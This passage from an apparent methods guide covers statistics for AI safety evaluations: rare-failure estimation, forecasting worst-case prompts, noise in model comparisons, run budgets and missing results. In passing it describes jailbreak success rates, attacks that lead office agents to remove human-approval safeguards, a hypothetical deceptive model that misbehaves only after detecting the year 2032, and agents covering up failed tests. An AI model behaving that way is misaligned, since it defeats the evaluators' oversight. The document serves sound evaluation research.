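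### Three hundred runs of one prompt

If an evaluator repeats one prompt 300 times without a failure, the 1% limit applies to that prompt alone and may not hold even for a reworded version of it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword 309 of the StrongREJECT requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model under test. Rewording sometimes changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

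Phi-4, an open-weight model from Microsoft, had an estimated chance of about one in a million of giving a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes. For the worst of the 25 rewordings, the estimate was 19%. An evaluator who ran the original request 300 times would almost certainly see no harmful answers, while 300 runs of that rewording would give about 57 (calculated).

Running 300 different prompts once each is better if they are drawn at random from the prompts users will send, because the 1% limit then applies to the average failure rate across all those prompts. Even so, if 0.5% of prompts always caused a failure, the test would miss all of them 22% of the time (calculated).

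Some failures have a trigger that no current prompt contains. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gave the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Clean runs before then provide almost no information about such a model, unless the evaluator happens to fake the date. A change in the inputs can also make a rare failure common, which is why Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, care about failures that are now too rare to matter.

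### Failures that take thousands of attempts

Angell and colleagues also sent the original 313 requests to five open-weight models that their developers had trained to be safe. They took one answer to each request at temperature zero, then drew 10,000 at temperature 1.0. They used an automatic judge to classify answers as harmful or not.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one, 10,000 attempts |
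|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For some requests, a harmful answer appeared only after 10,000 or more samples. The number of samples can also change how models rank. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but not after 1,000 samples per request.

Small errors by the judge could inflate the last column. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would still have at least one answer flagged on 63% of requests. But the judge flagged so few of Olmo-3's answers that its error rate there was probably no higher than about 2 in 100,000, assuming the rate was similar for all requests. At that rate, errors alone would cause at least one flag on about 18% of requests (calculated). They can't explain the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B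 unless the judge was much less reliable on that model's answers.

### Importance sampling

Drawing 10,000 answers to every prompt is expensive, and nearly all of them are harmless. *Importance sampling* draws answers from an altered version of the model that fails much more often, then corrects the estimated failure rate for the alteration.

Suppose a model can give only three answers to a question, and the evaluator wants the total probability of the two harmful ones:

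| Answer | Probability in the original | Probability in the altered version | Weight (original ÷ altered) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.9999 | 0.80 | not needed |
| Harmful answer A | 0.00008 | 0.15 | 0.00053 |
| Harmful answer B | 0.00002 | 0.05 | 0.0004 |

In 500 draws from the altered version, the evaluator can expect about 75 of answer A and 25 of answer B. Each harmful answer counts only as much as its weight, so the estimate is

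(75 × 0.00053 + 25 × 0.0004) / 500 = 0.0001

which is the true probability, 1 in 10,000. The standard error is about 9% of the estimate. The original model would give no harmful answer at all in 500 draws 95% of the time, and matching that precision with ordinary sampling would take about 1.2 million draws (calculated).

With only three possible answers, the evaluator could read off their probabilities. A real model has countless possible answers, and nobody can list the harmful ones in advance. But once an answer has appeared, the evaluator can multiply its token probabilities under each version to find how likely that version was to produce it, then use the results to calculate the weight.

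The method works badly when the altered version fails in different ways from the original. Suppose a third harmful answer has probability 0.00005 in the original but only 0.0001 in the altered version. A test of 500 draws would miss it 95% of the time, and the estimate would then be a third too low. When the answer did appear, its weight of 0.5 would make the estimate about seven times the true value. The method is *unbiased* because these errors average out over many repetitions, but a single estimate can still be far off (calculated).

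The real gain is therefore smaller than in the toy example. Angell and colleagues report that their method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples, compared with 10,000 for ordinary sampling.

That comparison is reliable only for the more common failures. When a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000, a set of 10,000 ordinary samples contains one on average and none 37% of the time (calculated), so it is a poor standard for judging estimates that low. Some of the estimates are far lower. Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to one request is 5 in a trillion, which nobody could check by ordinary sampling.

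Their method also requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators of commercial models often lack. They tested it only on single answers from models without extended reasoning. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) warns that deliberately causing many severe failures in agents may be dangerous even during an evaluation.

Other methods avoid the altered version. Liu and colleagues generate many answers from the original model, pausing at intervals to copy the unfinished answers that look most likely to fail and drop some of the others. If an answer with a weight of 0.01 is turned into ten copies, each copy gets a weight of 0.001, so the total stays the same and the estimate is unbiased. Misjudging which answers are likely to fail makes the estimate noisier but not systematically wrong.

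*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) describes a related method that needs only the model's outputs. It works up to a severe failure through a series of milder ones. For example, four successive steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10, give a combined probability of 1 in 10,000.

Evaluators can also correct for a deliberately skewed choice of prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), from OpenAI, describes replaying past conversations with a new model. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million, so the paper suggests oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for it. If all such failures occurred in a type of conversation that makes up 0.1% of use, a million conversations of that type would contain about 100 of them, compared with the 0.1 expected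 in an ordinary sample. The evaluator would then multiply the measured rate by 0.001 (calculated). This method would miss failures in any type of conversation that the evaluator had not identified as risky.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate the failure probability for one prompt. Before releasing a model, a developer also wants to know how high that probability will be for the worst of millions of prompts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict this from a few hundred prompts.

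One method starts with each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the probability that the model's answer shows the behaviour being tested. If two prompts have probabilities of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 million, a single run of either will usually not show the behaviour, but the first is a much stronger warning. The method then fits a trend to the ten highest probabilities in the evaluation set and extends it.

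The trend comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. The forecast relies on the assumption that −ln Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose Q(100) is 0.01% and Q(1,000) is 0.1%. Then −ln Q(n) falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. Applying the same factor twice more gives 5.18 and 3.89, so the forecast is 0.56% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 2.1% for the worst in 100,000 (calculated).

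Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological substances, mostly with Claude models. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over all their settings, which included evaluation sets of only 100 prompts, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the prompts instead of a trend to the worst ten, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

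They also forecast the chance of at least one failure over many prompts, which can be high even when each prompt is unlikely to cause one. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one is 63% (calculated).

In most of these tests, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence instead of sampling many answers. This takes little compute but misses other ways of saying the same thing. In a smaller test with repeated sampling, they correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst prompt's probability would exceed one half.

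Importance sampling could replace the shortcut. Angell and colleagues used their estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But this was an easy test, because the second set was only a little over twice as large as the first, and because they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every original request had versions in both sets (calculated).

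### Checking the estimates

To compare these methods, researchers need to score their estimates against known probabilities, and the usual measures of error don't suit rare events. If the true rate is one in a million, estimates of zero and two in a million have the same squared error, though the first implies that the failure is impossible. On a logarithmic scale, an estimate of zero has infinite error for any true rate above zero.

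Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a score that avoids both problems. For a true probability q and an estimate p, the penalty is

∫ (t − q) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt, taken from q to p

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero, and α sets how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. With α = 2 and a negligible ε, an estimate ten times too low incurs almost five times the penalty of one ten times too high (calculated). An estimator still gets the lowest average penalty by reporting the true probability rather than exaggerating it.

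The best method depended on α. A method that tended to overestimate did best when underestimates counted more than overestimates, and a less biased method often did best when the two errors counted about equally. Parulekar and Liu tested only small models with one to four layers, where the rare event was a single token with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Calculating the score requires known true probabilities, so it can help researchers choose a method in the laboratory, but they can't use it to check an estimate for a newly released model.

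Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, compute a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer, rather than an estimate. They search for harmful answers to a prompt and add up the exact probabilities of those they find. The true probability can't be lower than this sum, because it also includes any harmful answers they missed. The guarantee covers one fixed prompt and assumes that the classifier labels harmful answers correctly. In most of their experiments the classifier was a list of three keywords, so any answer that mentioned one counted as harmful.

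This is a lower limit. Deciding that a model is safe enough requires an upper limit, which still comes from the exact interval for ordinary runs. In one experiment on Llama 3.2 3B, the lower limit was about 6 in 10 million and the upper limit about 5%. For Phi-4, one lower limit was 4 × 10⁻³⁴. That proves the model can give the answer, but at that rate nobody would ever see it. A search can therefore find a real failure that has no practical importance, so an evaluation still needs to estimate how often the failure happens.

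### Where nobody can check

The main objection to forecasts of rare failures is that nobody can check them at the scale of real use, where they matter most. Jones and colleagues never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the size of the evaluation set, because finding the true answer at the scale of deployment would take millions to billions of queries. A forecast from 1,000 prompts to a billion spans six orders of magnitude, and a trend fitted to ten prompts may not hold that far. They also assumed that users' prompts would come from the same distribution as the evaluation prompts and that attackers wouldn't adapt to the model.

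*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* explains that noise usually makes such forecasts too high, and a bend in the trend can make them too high or too low. A rare kind of input missing from the evaluation set makes them too low, which is the dangerous error.

Jones and colleagues reply that, on a logarithmic scale, forecasting to a billion queries requires only a little more extrapolation than they have already tested. The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show that the trend continues. Their better reply is that a developer can keep measuring elicitation probabilities after release and update the forecast as real queries come in. This replaces one long extrapolation with a series of short ones and adds new kinds of input to the data. It would still give no warning of a new kind of prompt that causes a catastrophe the first time somebody sends it.

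Another reply is to change the model. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* reports that further training can make the worst failures much easier to forecast, with little or no loss of safety or of performance on the main task. But this makes them more predictable only for a given distribution of inputs, and doesn't address the inputs that the evaluation leaves out.

Researchers can at least check their methods at intermediate scales. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri tried to predict which harmful requests the model Qwen 3 4B would comply with at least once in 100,000 runs, among those it had refused 100 times out of 100. Their extrapolation method matched ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer runs, and it did better than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton, working with small models and single tokens, had found that importance sampling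 beat a different kind of extrapolation. Pernice and Aranguri's test measured how well the method separates requests the model would comply with from the rest, not how accurately it estimates the compliance rate for each request. They also warn that the trend they fitted may not hold elsewhere.

A high forecast is easier to act on than a low one. If a forecast suggests that one prompt in 100,000 will usually make the model fail, the evaluator can write more prompts like the worst ones found so far and run them until a failure appears. A low forecast doesn't point to any particular test, and releasing a model because of it means trusting that the trend holds at a scale nobody has tested.

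## Which noise is larger, and how to divide a budget of runs

When a behaviour is common enough to count directly, an evaluator still has to choose between more tasks and more repeats of each task. The choice depends largely on whether task-sampling noise or run-to-run noise is larger. On the LeetCode problems, task-sampling noise contributed about three times as much variance as run-to-run noise (calculated). For the coding agent DeepSWE-preview, the two contributed about equally. Both results are for a single model's score, whereas most evaluations compare two models.

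### When two models take the same test

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured run-to-run and task-sampling noise in comparisons between models. Wang collected millions of scored answers and compared every pair of models on the same questions, which gave more than 100,000 pairs across many tests and settings. For each pair, Wang calculated the variance of the question-by-question differences in score. Where the models had answered each question several times, Wang could also split this variance into the two kinds of noise.

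Run-to-run noise was usually larger than the noise from task sampling. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems that each model answered about 1,000 times, the standard error from task sampling was typically less than half that from run-to-run noise. For two versions of a coding model trained from the same starting point, it was about one sixth.

Models of similar ability mostly fail on the same questions, so pairing their scores by question cancels most of the task-sampling noise. Run-to-run noise remains because chance affects each model's runs separately, and the difference between their scores includes the noise from both.

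Wang illustrates the gain with HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, for two models that each solve about half of them:

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 4 points | 8 points |
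| Paired, many answers averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Averaging removes run-to-run noise and pairing removes most task-sampling noise, so either alone leaves a lot of noise. The last column shows thresholds for significance, not minimum detectable effects. If the true difference were 11 points, the measured difference would exceed the 11-point threshold only about half the time. For 80% power, the true difference must be about 15 points in the top row and 3 to 6 points in the bottom row (calculated).

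Results from the two coding models on the 500 bugs of SWE-bench Verified show the same gain in practice. The models were indistinguishable in an unpaired analysis. With pairing, the difference between them was 1.7 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. When Wang also averaged each model's results over five consecutive checkpoints, the difference rose to 3.5 standard errors.

With one answer per question, the total noise was easy to predict. On most tests, the standard error of the difference between two similar models was about

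√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the accuracy of either model and n is the number of questions. This is the standard error of one model's score, so an evaluator can estimate it from a published accuracy. An unpaired comparison would have a standard error about 1.4 times as large.

Wang explains the rule by assuming that success rates on the questions follow a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution, which puts most questions near 0% or 100%. Half the variance of a single result then comes from differences between questions and half from differences between runs. If two models have the same success rate on every question, pairing cancels the variance from differences between questions, leaving each model's run-to-run variance, which together add up to p(1 − p).

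DeepSWE-preview, which solves 34.4% of 500 tasks, fits this curve well. The curve predicts a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points between sweeps (calculated), and Bjarnason and colleagues measured the same value. The curve also predicts 1.5 points for Devstral-2, which solves 63.5%, but they measured 1.1.

### Where the finding may not hold

On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, task-sampling noise was larger than run-to-run noise at a temperature of 0.2. At 0.8, run-to-run noise was larger, though total noise was about the same. Wang's rule also failed on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU when models scored close to chance. Some Llama models had more task-sampling noise than other models because they gave unusually consistent answers, probably due to faulty settings in the software that ran them.

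The main limitation for safety evaluators is that all of Wang's data come from tests of whether answers are correct. Which scenarios are hard may vary more between models in safety tests, particularly if their developers trained them to refuse different things. In EVA-Bench, for instance, the hard scenarios differed widely from model to model. Wang also didn't correct for related questions, so the estimates of task-sampling noise may be too low for tests that contain several versions of the same question.

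### Why both views can be right

For DeepSWE-preview, run-to-run noise and task-sampling noise each have a standard error of about 1.5 points after one sweep, and repeats shrink only the first. Ten sweeps therefore reduce the combined standard error only from 2.1 points to 1.6 when the score is used to estimate how the agent would do on similar tasks. People who favour more tasks are right that repeats achieve little for this purpose.

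Now suppose the evaluator compares DeepSWE-preview with a second agent that has the same average score and the same amount of noise. The variance of the difference after K sweeps of each agent is

2 × 1.5² × (1 − r) + 2 × 1.5²/K

where r is the correlation between the two agents' true success rates across tasks. It is zero if each agent gets its own tasks, and close to 1 if both find the same tasks hard.

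| Standard error of the difference (calculated) | One sweep each | Ten sweeps each | Unlimited sweeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different tasks for each agent | 3.0 points | 2.2 points | 2.1 points |
| Same tasks, r = 0.5 | 2.6 points | 1.6 points | 1.5 points |
| Same tasks, r = 0.75 | 2.4 points | 1.3 points | 1.1 points |
| Same tasks, r = 0.97 | 2.2 points | 0.8 points | 0.4 points |

In this example, a correlation of 0.75 makes the task-sampling error half the run-to-run error, as on MATH500, and a correlation of 0.97 makes it about one sixth, as for the two coding models. Running ten sweeps instead of one then reduces the standard error by nearly half in the first case and nearly two thirds in the second. Even on the LeetCode problems, run-to-run noise would be larger than task-sampling noise when comparing two models whose success rates had a correlation above about 0.66 (calculated).

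New tasks are still at least as good as repeats if they cost nothing. With r = 0.75, running 5,000 different tasks once would give a standard error of 0.75 points, against 1.3 for running 500 tasks ten times. With r = 0.97, the figures are 0.7 and 0.8 (calculated), so writing another 4,500 tasks would hardly be worth it. Evaluators can therefore rely heavily on repeats when they compare two versions of one model, but not when they estimate a single model's general rate.

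### How many runs each condition needs

Safety evaluations often compare one model under two conditions, such as with and without a safety instruction. The table applies the formula used earlier for The Last Ones to several pairs of true rates, with 80% power and the usual 0.05 significance threshold. The last two columns show the effect of repeating each scenario ten times.

| True rates | Independent runs | Ten repeats, different scenarios in each condition | Ten repeats, same scenarios in both conditions |
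|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 385 | 2,100 | 670 |
| 10% and 20% | 200 | 1,100 | 340 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 | 2,400 | 760 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 | 12,700 | 4,100 |

(All figures are runs per condition, calculated and rounded.)

Detecting a doubling takes many more runs when the behaviour is rare, because the absolute gap is smaller. To get the last two columns, multiply the number of independent runs by

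D = (1 − ρ) + m × ρ × (1 − r)

m is the number of runs of each scenario in each condition, and ρ is the share of the variance in a single result that comes from differences between scenarios. As before, r is the correlation between the scenarios' true rates in the two conditions. The table uses ρ = 0.5, as for DeepSWE-preview, and r = 0.75 where the conditions share scenarios. D is therefore 1.75 in the column for shared scenarios and 5.5 in the other.

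If r is greater than 1 − 1/m, D is below 1, so pairing saves more runs than repetition wastes. This requires a correlation above two thirds with three repeats and above 0.9 with ten. If an evaluator wants a result for these scenarios only, differences between scenarios add no uncertainty, so the evaluator can set r to 1.

### Eighteen comparisons at once

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested whether agents that refuse a harmful request in words also refrain from carrying it out. They gave six models 42 scenarios, each worded two ways, in which the user asked for something forbidden, such as access to patient records. The system prompt (a model's standing instructions) was neutral, stressed safety or encouraged the use of tools. Separately, software left the agent's tool calls alone, recorded violations or blocked them. Cartagena and Teixeira ran every combination three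 times.

Comparing the three prompts two at a time for six models takes 18 comparisons. If no prompt had any effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would still have a p-value below 0.05 about 60% of the time (calculated). The *Bonferroni correction* limits this chance to at most 5% by dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.05/18, or about 0.0028. All 18 differences had p-values below 0.05, and 16 had p-values below the corrected threshold. Keeping 80% power with the corrected threshold takes about 1.9 times as many runs (calculated).

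*Holm's method* gives the same protection as Bonferroni and loses less power. The evaluator sorts the p-values, multiplies the smallest by the number of comparisons, the next by one fewer, and so on. If an adjusted value is lower than the one before it, the evaluator raises it to match. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (Necula, 2026) used this method for six comparisons between four versions of a coding task. The fifth-smallest p-value was about 0.0025, which Holm's method doubled to 0.0049. Bonferroni would have multiplied it by six, to about 0.015 (calculated).

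Either correction reduces false alarms but increases misses. Someone screening for dangerous behaviour may prefer to keep the 0.05 threshold, accept about one false alarm in 18 comparisons, and retest any suspicious result with new runs.

Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge that their test treats the three repeats as independent, which they say makes the standard errors too small. As a check, they repeated the analysis with one randomly chosen run of each combination. Thirteen of the 16 differences remained significant, and the three that did not were the smallest. The safety prompt had raised the share of runs without a forbidden tool call by 15 to 42 points, an effect large enough to remain significant for all six models with a single run of each combination.

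Their test also doesn't account for all three prompts using the same scenarios, which makes the standard errors too large. The two mistakes partly offset each other, but the published averages don't show which is bigger. A cluster bootstrap that keeps each scenario's runs under all three prompts together would correct both.

The paper reports about 252 runs per model and prompt, and a minimum detectable effect of 10 to 13 points. Those figures are right for comparisons within one mode of the tool-call software. For comparisons between prompts, the reported p-values fit about 756 runs per prompt, so these comparisons appear to combine all three modes. If so, they could detect differences of about 7 points, and the check with one run of each combination probably used about 252 runs per prompt, not the 84 reported (calculated).

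The minimum detectable effect matters most for the paper's negative result, that blocking forbidden tool calls did not detectably change how often models attempted them. The largest difference for any model was 4.5 points. With 252 runs in each group and a rate near 30%, the 95% interval for such a difference is about −4 to 13 points (calculated). Cartagena and Teixeira say in their results that they can't rule out a smaller deterrent effect, but they claim in their introduction that models attempt forbidden calls "at the same rate" with and without blocking.

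In an even clearer example, Necula's study compared a version of the agent that received error messages before trying again with one that simply tried again. Both got 69 of 90 answers right, from three runs on each of 30 tasks. When Necula resampled whole tasks, the 95% interval for the difference ran from −12 to 13 points. Necula concludes that the error messages were useless. That may be true, but 30 tasks are too few to rule out a difference of ten points in either direction.

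### One run per scenario, or ten

In *Boiling the Frog*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026) ran nine models once on each of 157 sequences of requests, which gave about 156 scored results per model. Each model acts as an agent in a simulated office, where a user typically makes several harmless requests and then a risky one, such as removing the need for human approval from a software-release policy. An attack succeeds if the agent leaves the file in an unsafe state.

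Attacks succeeded 20.5% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 92.9% against Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a gap far too large to be noise. But the four most resistant models had rates between 20.5% and 25.0%, which are too close to rank reliably. By Wang's rule, the standard error of a difference between two of them is about 3.3 points, so they would have to differ by at least 6.5 points for the difference to be significant (calculated).

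For models in the middle of the ranking, the choice of analysis could change the conclusion. Attacks succeeded 41.7% of the time against DeepSeek V4 Pro and 50.6% against Devstral 2512. That gap is 1.6 standard errors in an unpaired comparison, which isn't significant, and 2.2 by Wang's rule, which is significant (calculated). Bisconti and colleagues could find out which is right from their existing results by comparing the two models sequence by sequence. Even a gap of 2.2 standard errors would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 36 pairs of models.

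One run per sequence gives a reasonable standard error for a model's average. A small complication is that only 135 of the sequences contain a risky request, so some must have produced more than one of the 156 results, and those results are probably related. Bisconti and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate variation within a sequence from one run, and they recommend repeating runs and breaking down the variance.

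The results for individual categories are much less certain. In scenarios about losing control of AI systems, attacks succeeded 80% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5. All nine models' rates in this category are multiples of 10%, which suggests the category has ten sequences. The exact 95% interval for 8 successes in 10 runs is 44% to 97% (calculated).

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) used fewer scenarios and more repeats. The Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes tested three unnamed models on 12 office tasks involving sensitive data, six designed by each institute. Each institute used its own software to run every model ten times on each of the 12 tasks.

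In Singapore's runs of its own six scenarios, Model A met every safety criterion in 31 of 60 runs. If the runs were independent, the standard error would be 6.5 percentage points. But the results depended heavily on the scenario, and Model A never met all the criteria in one about a delayed delivery. If 70% of the variance came from differences between scenarios, the 60 runs would be as informative as about eight independent runs, and the standard error would be about 17 points (calculated).

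Having only six scenarios also limits comparisons between models. A *sign test* counts the scenarios in which each model did better. Even if one model did better in all six, the p-value would be 2/64, or 0.03, and running more repeats could not lower it. With all 12 scenarios, the lowest possible p-value is 0.0005 (calculated).

Ten repeats did help identify systematic problems with individual scenarios, because a model that fails the same scenario ten times out of ten is unlikely to have done so by bad luck. But for scenarios that one-sided, three or four repeats would have shown nearly as much, and the remaining runs could have gone to new scenarios.

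The testing software is another source of variation. On Singapore's six scenarios, Model B met every criterion for doing the task correctly in 35 of 60 runs with Singapore's software but only 21 of 60 with Korea's. If the runs were independent, chance would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time (calculated). The way an institute builds its tools and simulated users can therefore change the result, and adding runs or scenarios on the same software would not reveal this.

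### Planning 600 runs

Suppose an evaluator has a budget of 600 runs of one agent, which takes a harmful action in about 20% of runs. The evaluator wants to know whether a safety instruction reduces that rate.

The evaluator should first state the claim and the smallest effect that would matter. Wang points out that with enough repeats even a consistent one-point difference becomes statistically significant, so an evaluator can't use significance to judge whether a difference is important. Here the claim is that the instruction lowers the rate across scenarios of this kind, and the smallest fall that matters is 10 points.

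How to divide the runs depends on the claim being tested. An evaluator with 600 runs who wants to check whether an agent ever fulfils any of 12 particular requests could run each request 50 times. If the agent never fulfilled a given request in its 50 runs, the failure rate for that request would be at most 5.8%. To estimate an upper limit on the average failure rate in ordinary use, the evaluator could instead draw 600 different prompts from that use and run each once. If there were no failures, the average rate would be at most 0.5%. Both limits are calculated at 95% confidence.

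For the safety instruction, the evaluator might begin with a pilot of 120 runs, running 20 scenarios three times in each condition. The evaluator should save the results for each scenario, not just the total for each sweep. In Wang's example with 100 questions and five answers to each, an estimate of run-to-run variance from the five totals had about 500 times the variance of an estimate from the individual questions.

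The evaluator can then estimate both noises:

1. For each scenario and condition, calculate the variance of the three results, dividing by two rather than three. Suppose this averages 0.10 without the instruction and 0.06 with it, or 0.16 in total.
2. For each scenario, subtract the average result in one condition from the average in the other. Suppose the variance of the 20 differences is 0.093.
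3. Subtract the run-to-run noise that remains in those differences, which is 0.16/3, or 0.053. This leaves 0.04 as the task-sampling variance, ω².

Without step 3, the estimate of task-sampling variance would more than double. In Wang's test on MATH500 with five answers per question, leaving out a similar correction caused an error of about 70% even with 2,000 questions.

With n scenarios and K runs of each in both conditions, the variance of the measured effect is (0.04 + 0.16/K)/n. The evaluator can use this formula to compare ways of dividing the 600 runs, including the pilot:

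| Scenarios | Runs of each per condition | Standard error (calculated) | Smallest fall detected with 80% power (calculated) | Power to detect a 10-point fall (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 3.1 points | 8.6 points | 91% |
| 60 | 5 | 3.5 points | 9.7 points | 82% |
| 30 | 10 | 4.3 points | 12.1 points | 64% |
| 20 | 15 | 5.0 points | 14.1 points | 51% |

The evaluation needs at least 60 scenarios for 80% power. But the pilot's estimates are rough, because they come from only 20 scenarios. If ω² were 0.07, 60 scenarios could detect only falls of about 11.6 points or more, while 100 could still detect a fall of 9.8 (calculated). Using 100 scenarios would therefore be safer if the evaluator can write that many.

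If the budget must also cover writing the scenarios, the formula from Zhou and colleagues can set the number of repeats. For a paired comparison, it uses the ratio of the two variances, here 0.16/0.04, and the cost of one run in each condition. If a scenario costs $500 to write, the formula gives about three runs per condition when a run costs $100, and about seven when a run costs $20 (calculated).

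Before using the remaining 480 runs, the evaluator should simulate the chosen design, because the formulas may be inaccurate when harmful actions are uncommon. The simulation generates scenarios whose rates vary as much as in the pilot, with a 10-point average effect, then draws random results for each run. It applies the planned test to those results and repeats this several thousand times. The share of significant results estimates the power. A second simulation with no effect should give significant results about 5% of the time, and if it gives many more, the test needs changing.

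The evaluator can include the pilot's results in the final analysis if they used them only to plan the number of scenarios and repeats. If they chose one outcome out of several because it showed the largest effect in the pilot, the pilot's results for that outcome would be biased upwards, and the final analysis should include only the new runs.

The plan also has to allow for every comparison the evaluator will report. If the 600 runs had to cover three models instead of one, the evaluator could run each model once per condition on 100 scenarios. With the same variances and a Bonferroni correction for three comparisons, the smallest fall this design could detect with 80% power would be about 14 points (calculated). The instruction would have to prevent more than two thirds of the harmful actions before the evaluator could expect to detect its effect on any one model.

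## What to do with failed, excluded and missing runs

Many runs don't give a usable result, although the plan for 600 runs assumes that they all do. The software crashes, or the agent runs out of turns, tokens or time. The model refuses the task, or a safety filter blocks its answer. Sometimes the model answers, but the scoring software can't read the answer or the grading model refuses to grade it.

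Larger blocks of results can go missing too. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested 25 models as *judges*, meaning models that grade other models' output. Two of them stopped partway through one set of questions because the researchers' account ran out of money. Bellibatlu and colleagues also withdrew four other models because the providers' free services were too slow. (Losing a whole model matters most for a correlation across models.)

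### Missing at random, or not

Results are *missing at random* if, among runs with the same recorded details, such as the task and the model, the chance that a result is missing doesn't depend on what the result would have been. For example, a simulated office's mail server might crash more often in some scenarios than in others, but equally often within each scenario in runs that would have been safe and runs that would have been unsafe. The results lost to these crashes are missing at random, even though they are concentrated in a few scenarios.

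Results are *missing not at random* if the chance that a result is missing depends on what it would have been. An agent that tries to get around a safety rule may need extra steps and hit its turn limit more often, so unsafe runs would be overrepresented among the timeouts. Safe runs can also be overrepresented, if agents get stuck repeating a harmless command until they time out. The evaluator can't tell from the finished runs which of these is happening, because checking would require the missing results.

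### Ten runs that time out

Suppose an evaluator runs an agent 50 times. Ten runs time out, and 8 of the other 40 are unsafe. If the evaluator drops the timeouts, the unsafe rate is 8/40, or 20%. If all ten had finished safely, the rate would be 8/50, or 16%. If all ten had been unsafe, it would be 18/50, or 36%. So if every run had finished, the rate for these 50 runs would have been between 16% and 36%, whatever caused the timeouts. These limits are called *worst-case bounds*.

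These bounds allow for the missing results but not for chance. To allow for both, the evaluator can take the lower end of the exact 95% interval for 8 of 50 and the upper end of the interval for 18 of 50, which gives 7% to 51%. Dropping the timeouts gives an interval of 9% to 36% (calculated). More runs would reduce only the uncertainty from chance. If the evaluator ran the agent 5,000 times and a fifth of the runs still timed out, the worst-case bounds would still be 20 percentage points apart, because the gap between them equals the share of missing results.

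Missing runs make comparisons even more uncertain, because both conditions have them. Suppose that with a safety instruction, ten runs again time out and 4 of the other 40 are unsafe. Among finished runs, the instruction halves the unsafe rate, from 20% to 10%. But the bounds with the instruction are 8% and 28%, so its true effect on these runs could be anything from a fall of 28 points to a rise of 12 (calculated). The extremes are unlikely, since they require the timeouts to be all safe in one condition and all unsafe in the other.

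Reading the transcripts can narrow the bounds. If the agent had already taken the harmful action in three of the ten timed-out runs, those three count as unsafe. The lower bound rises to 11/50, or 22%, so the 20% from dropping the timeouts is too low to be possible (calculated).

*AGENTS4D* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle in a test of office agents that encounter malicious instructions. It counts a run as unsafe if any sign of harm from a list fixed in advance appears, whether or not the agent finishes its task. It calls a run inconclusive only if missing records or a technical failure prevents a verdict, so a run in which the agent merely fails its task still counts in the safety results.

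### Runs that never reach the risky part

Some unsafe behaviour is possible only late in a task. An agent can't cover up a failed test, for example, until it has written the code and tested it. If 30% of runs get that far, 20 runs give six informative ones on average, with an 11% chance of three or fewer (calculated).

If six runs reach the late stage and the agent behaves well in all of them, the 95% upper limit on its unsafe rate at that stage is 39%. With 20 such runs, the limit would be 14%, but the evaluator would need about 67 runs in total to get them (calculated). This total is hard to plan for because completion rates differ so much between models and tasks. An evaluator can save money by starting runs from a saved state just before the risky stage, but the agent then inherits work it didn't do and may behave differently.

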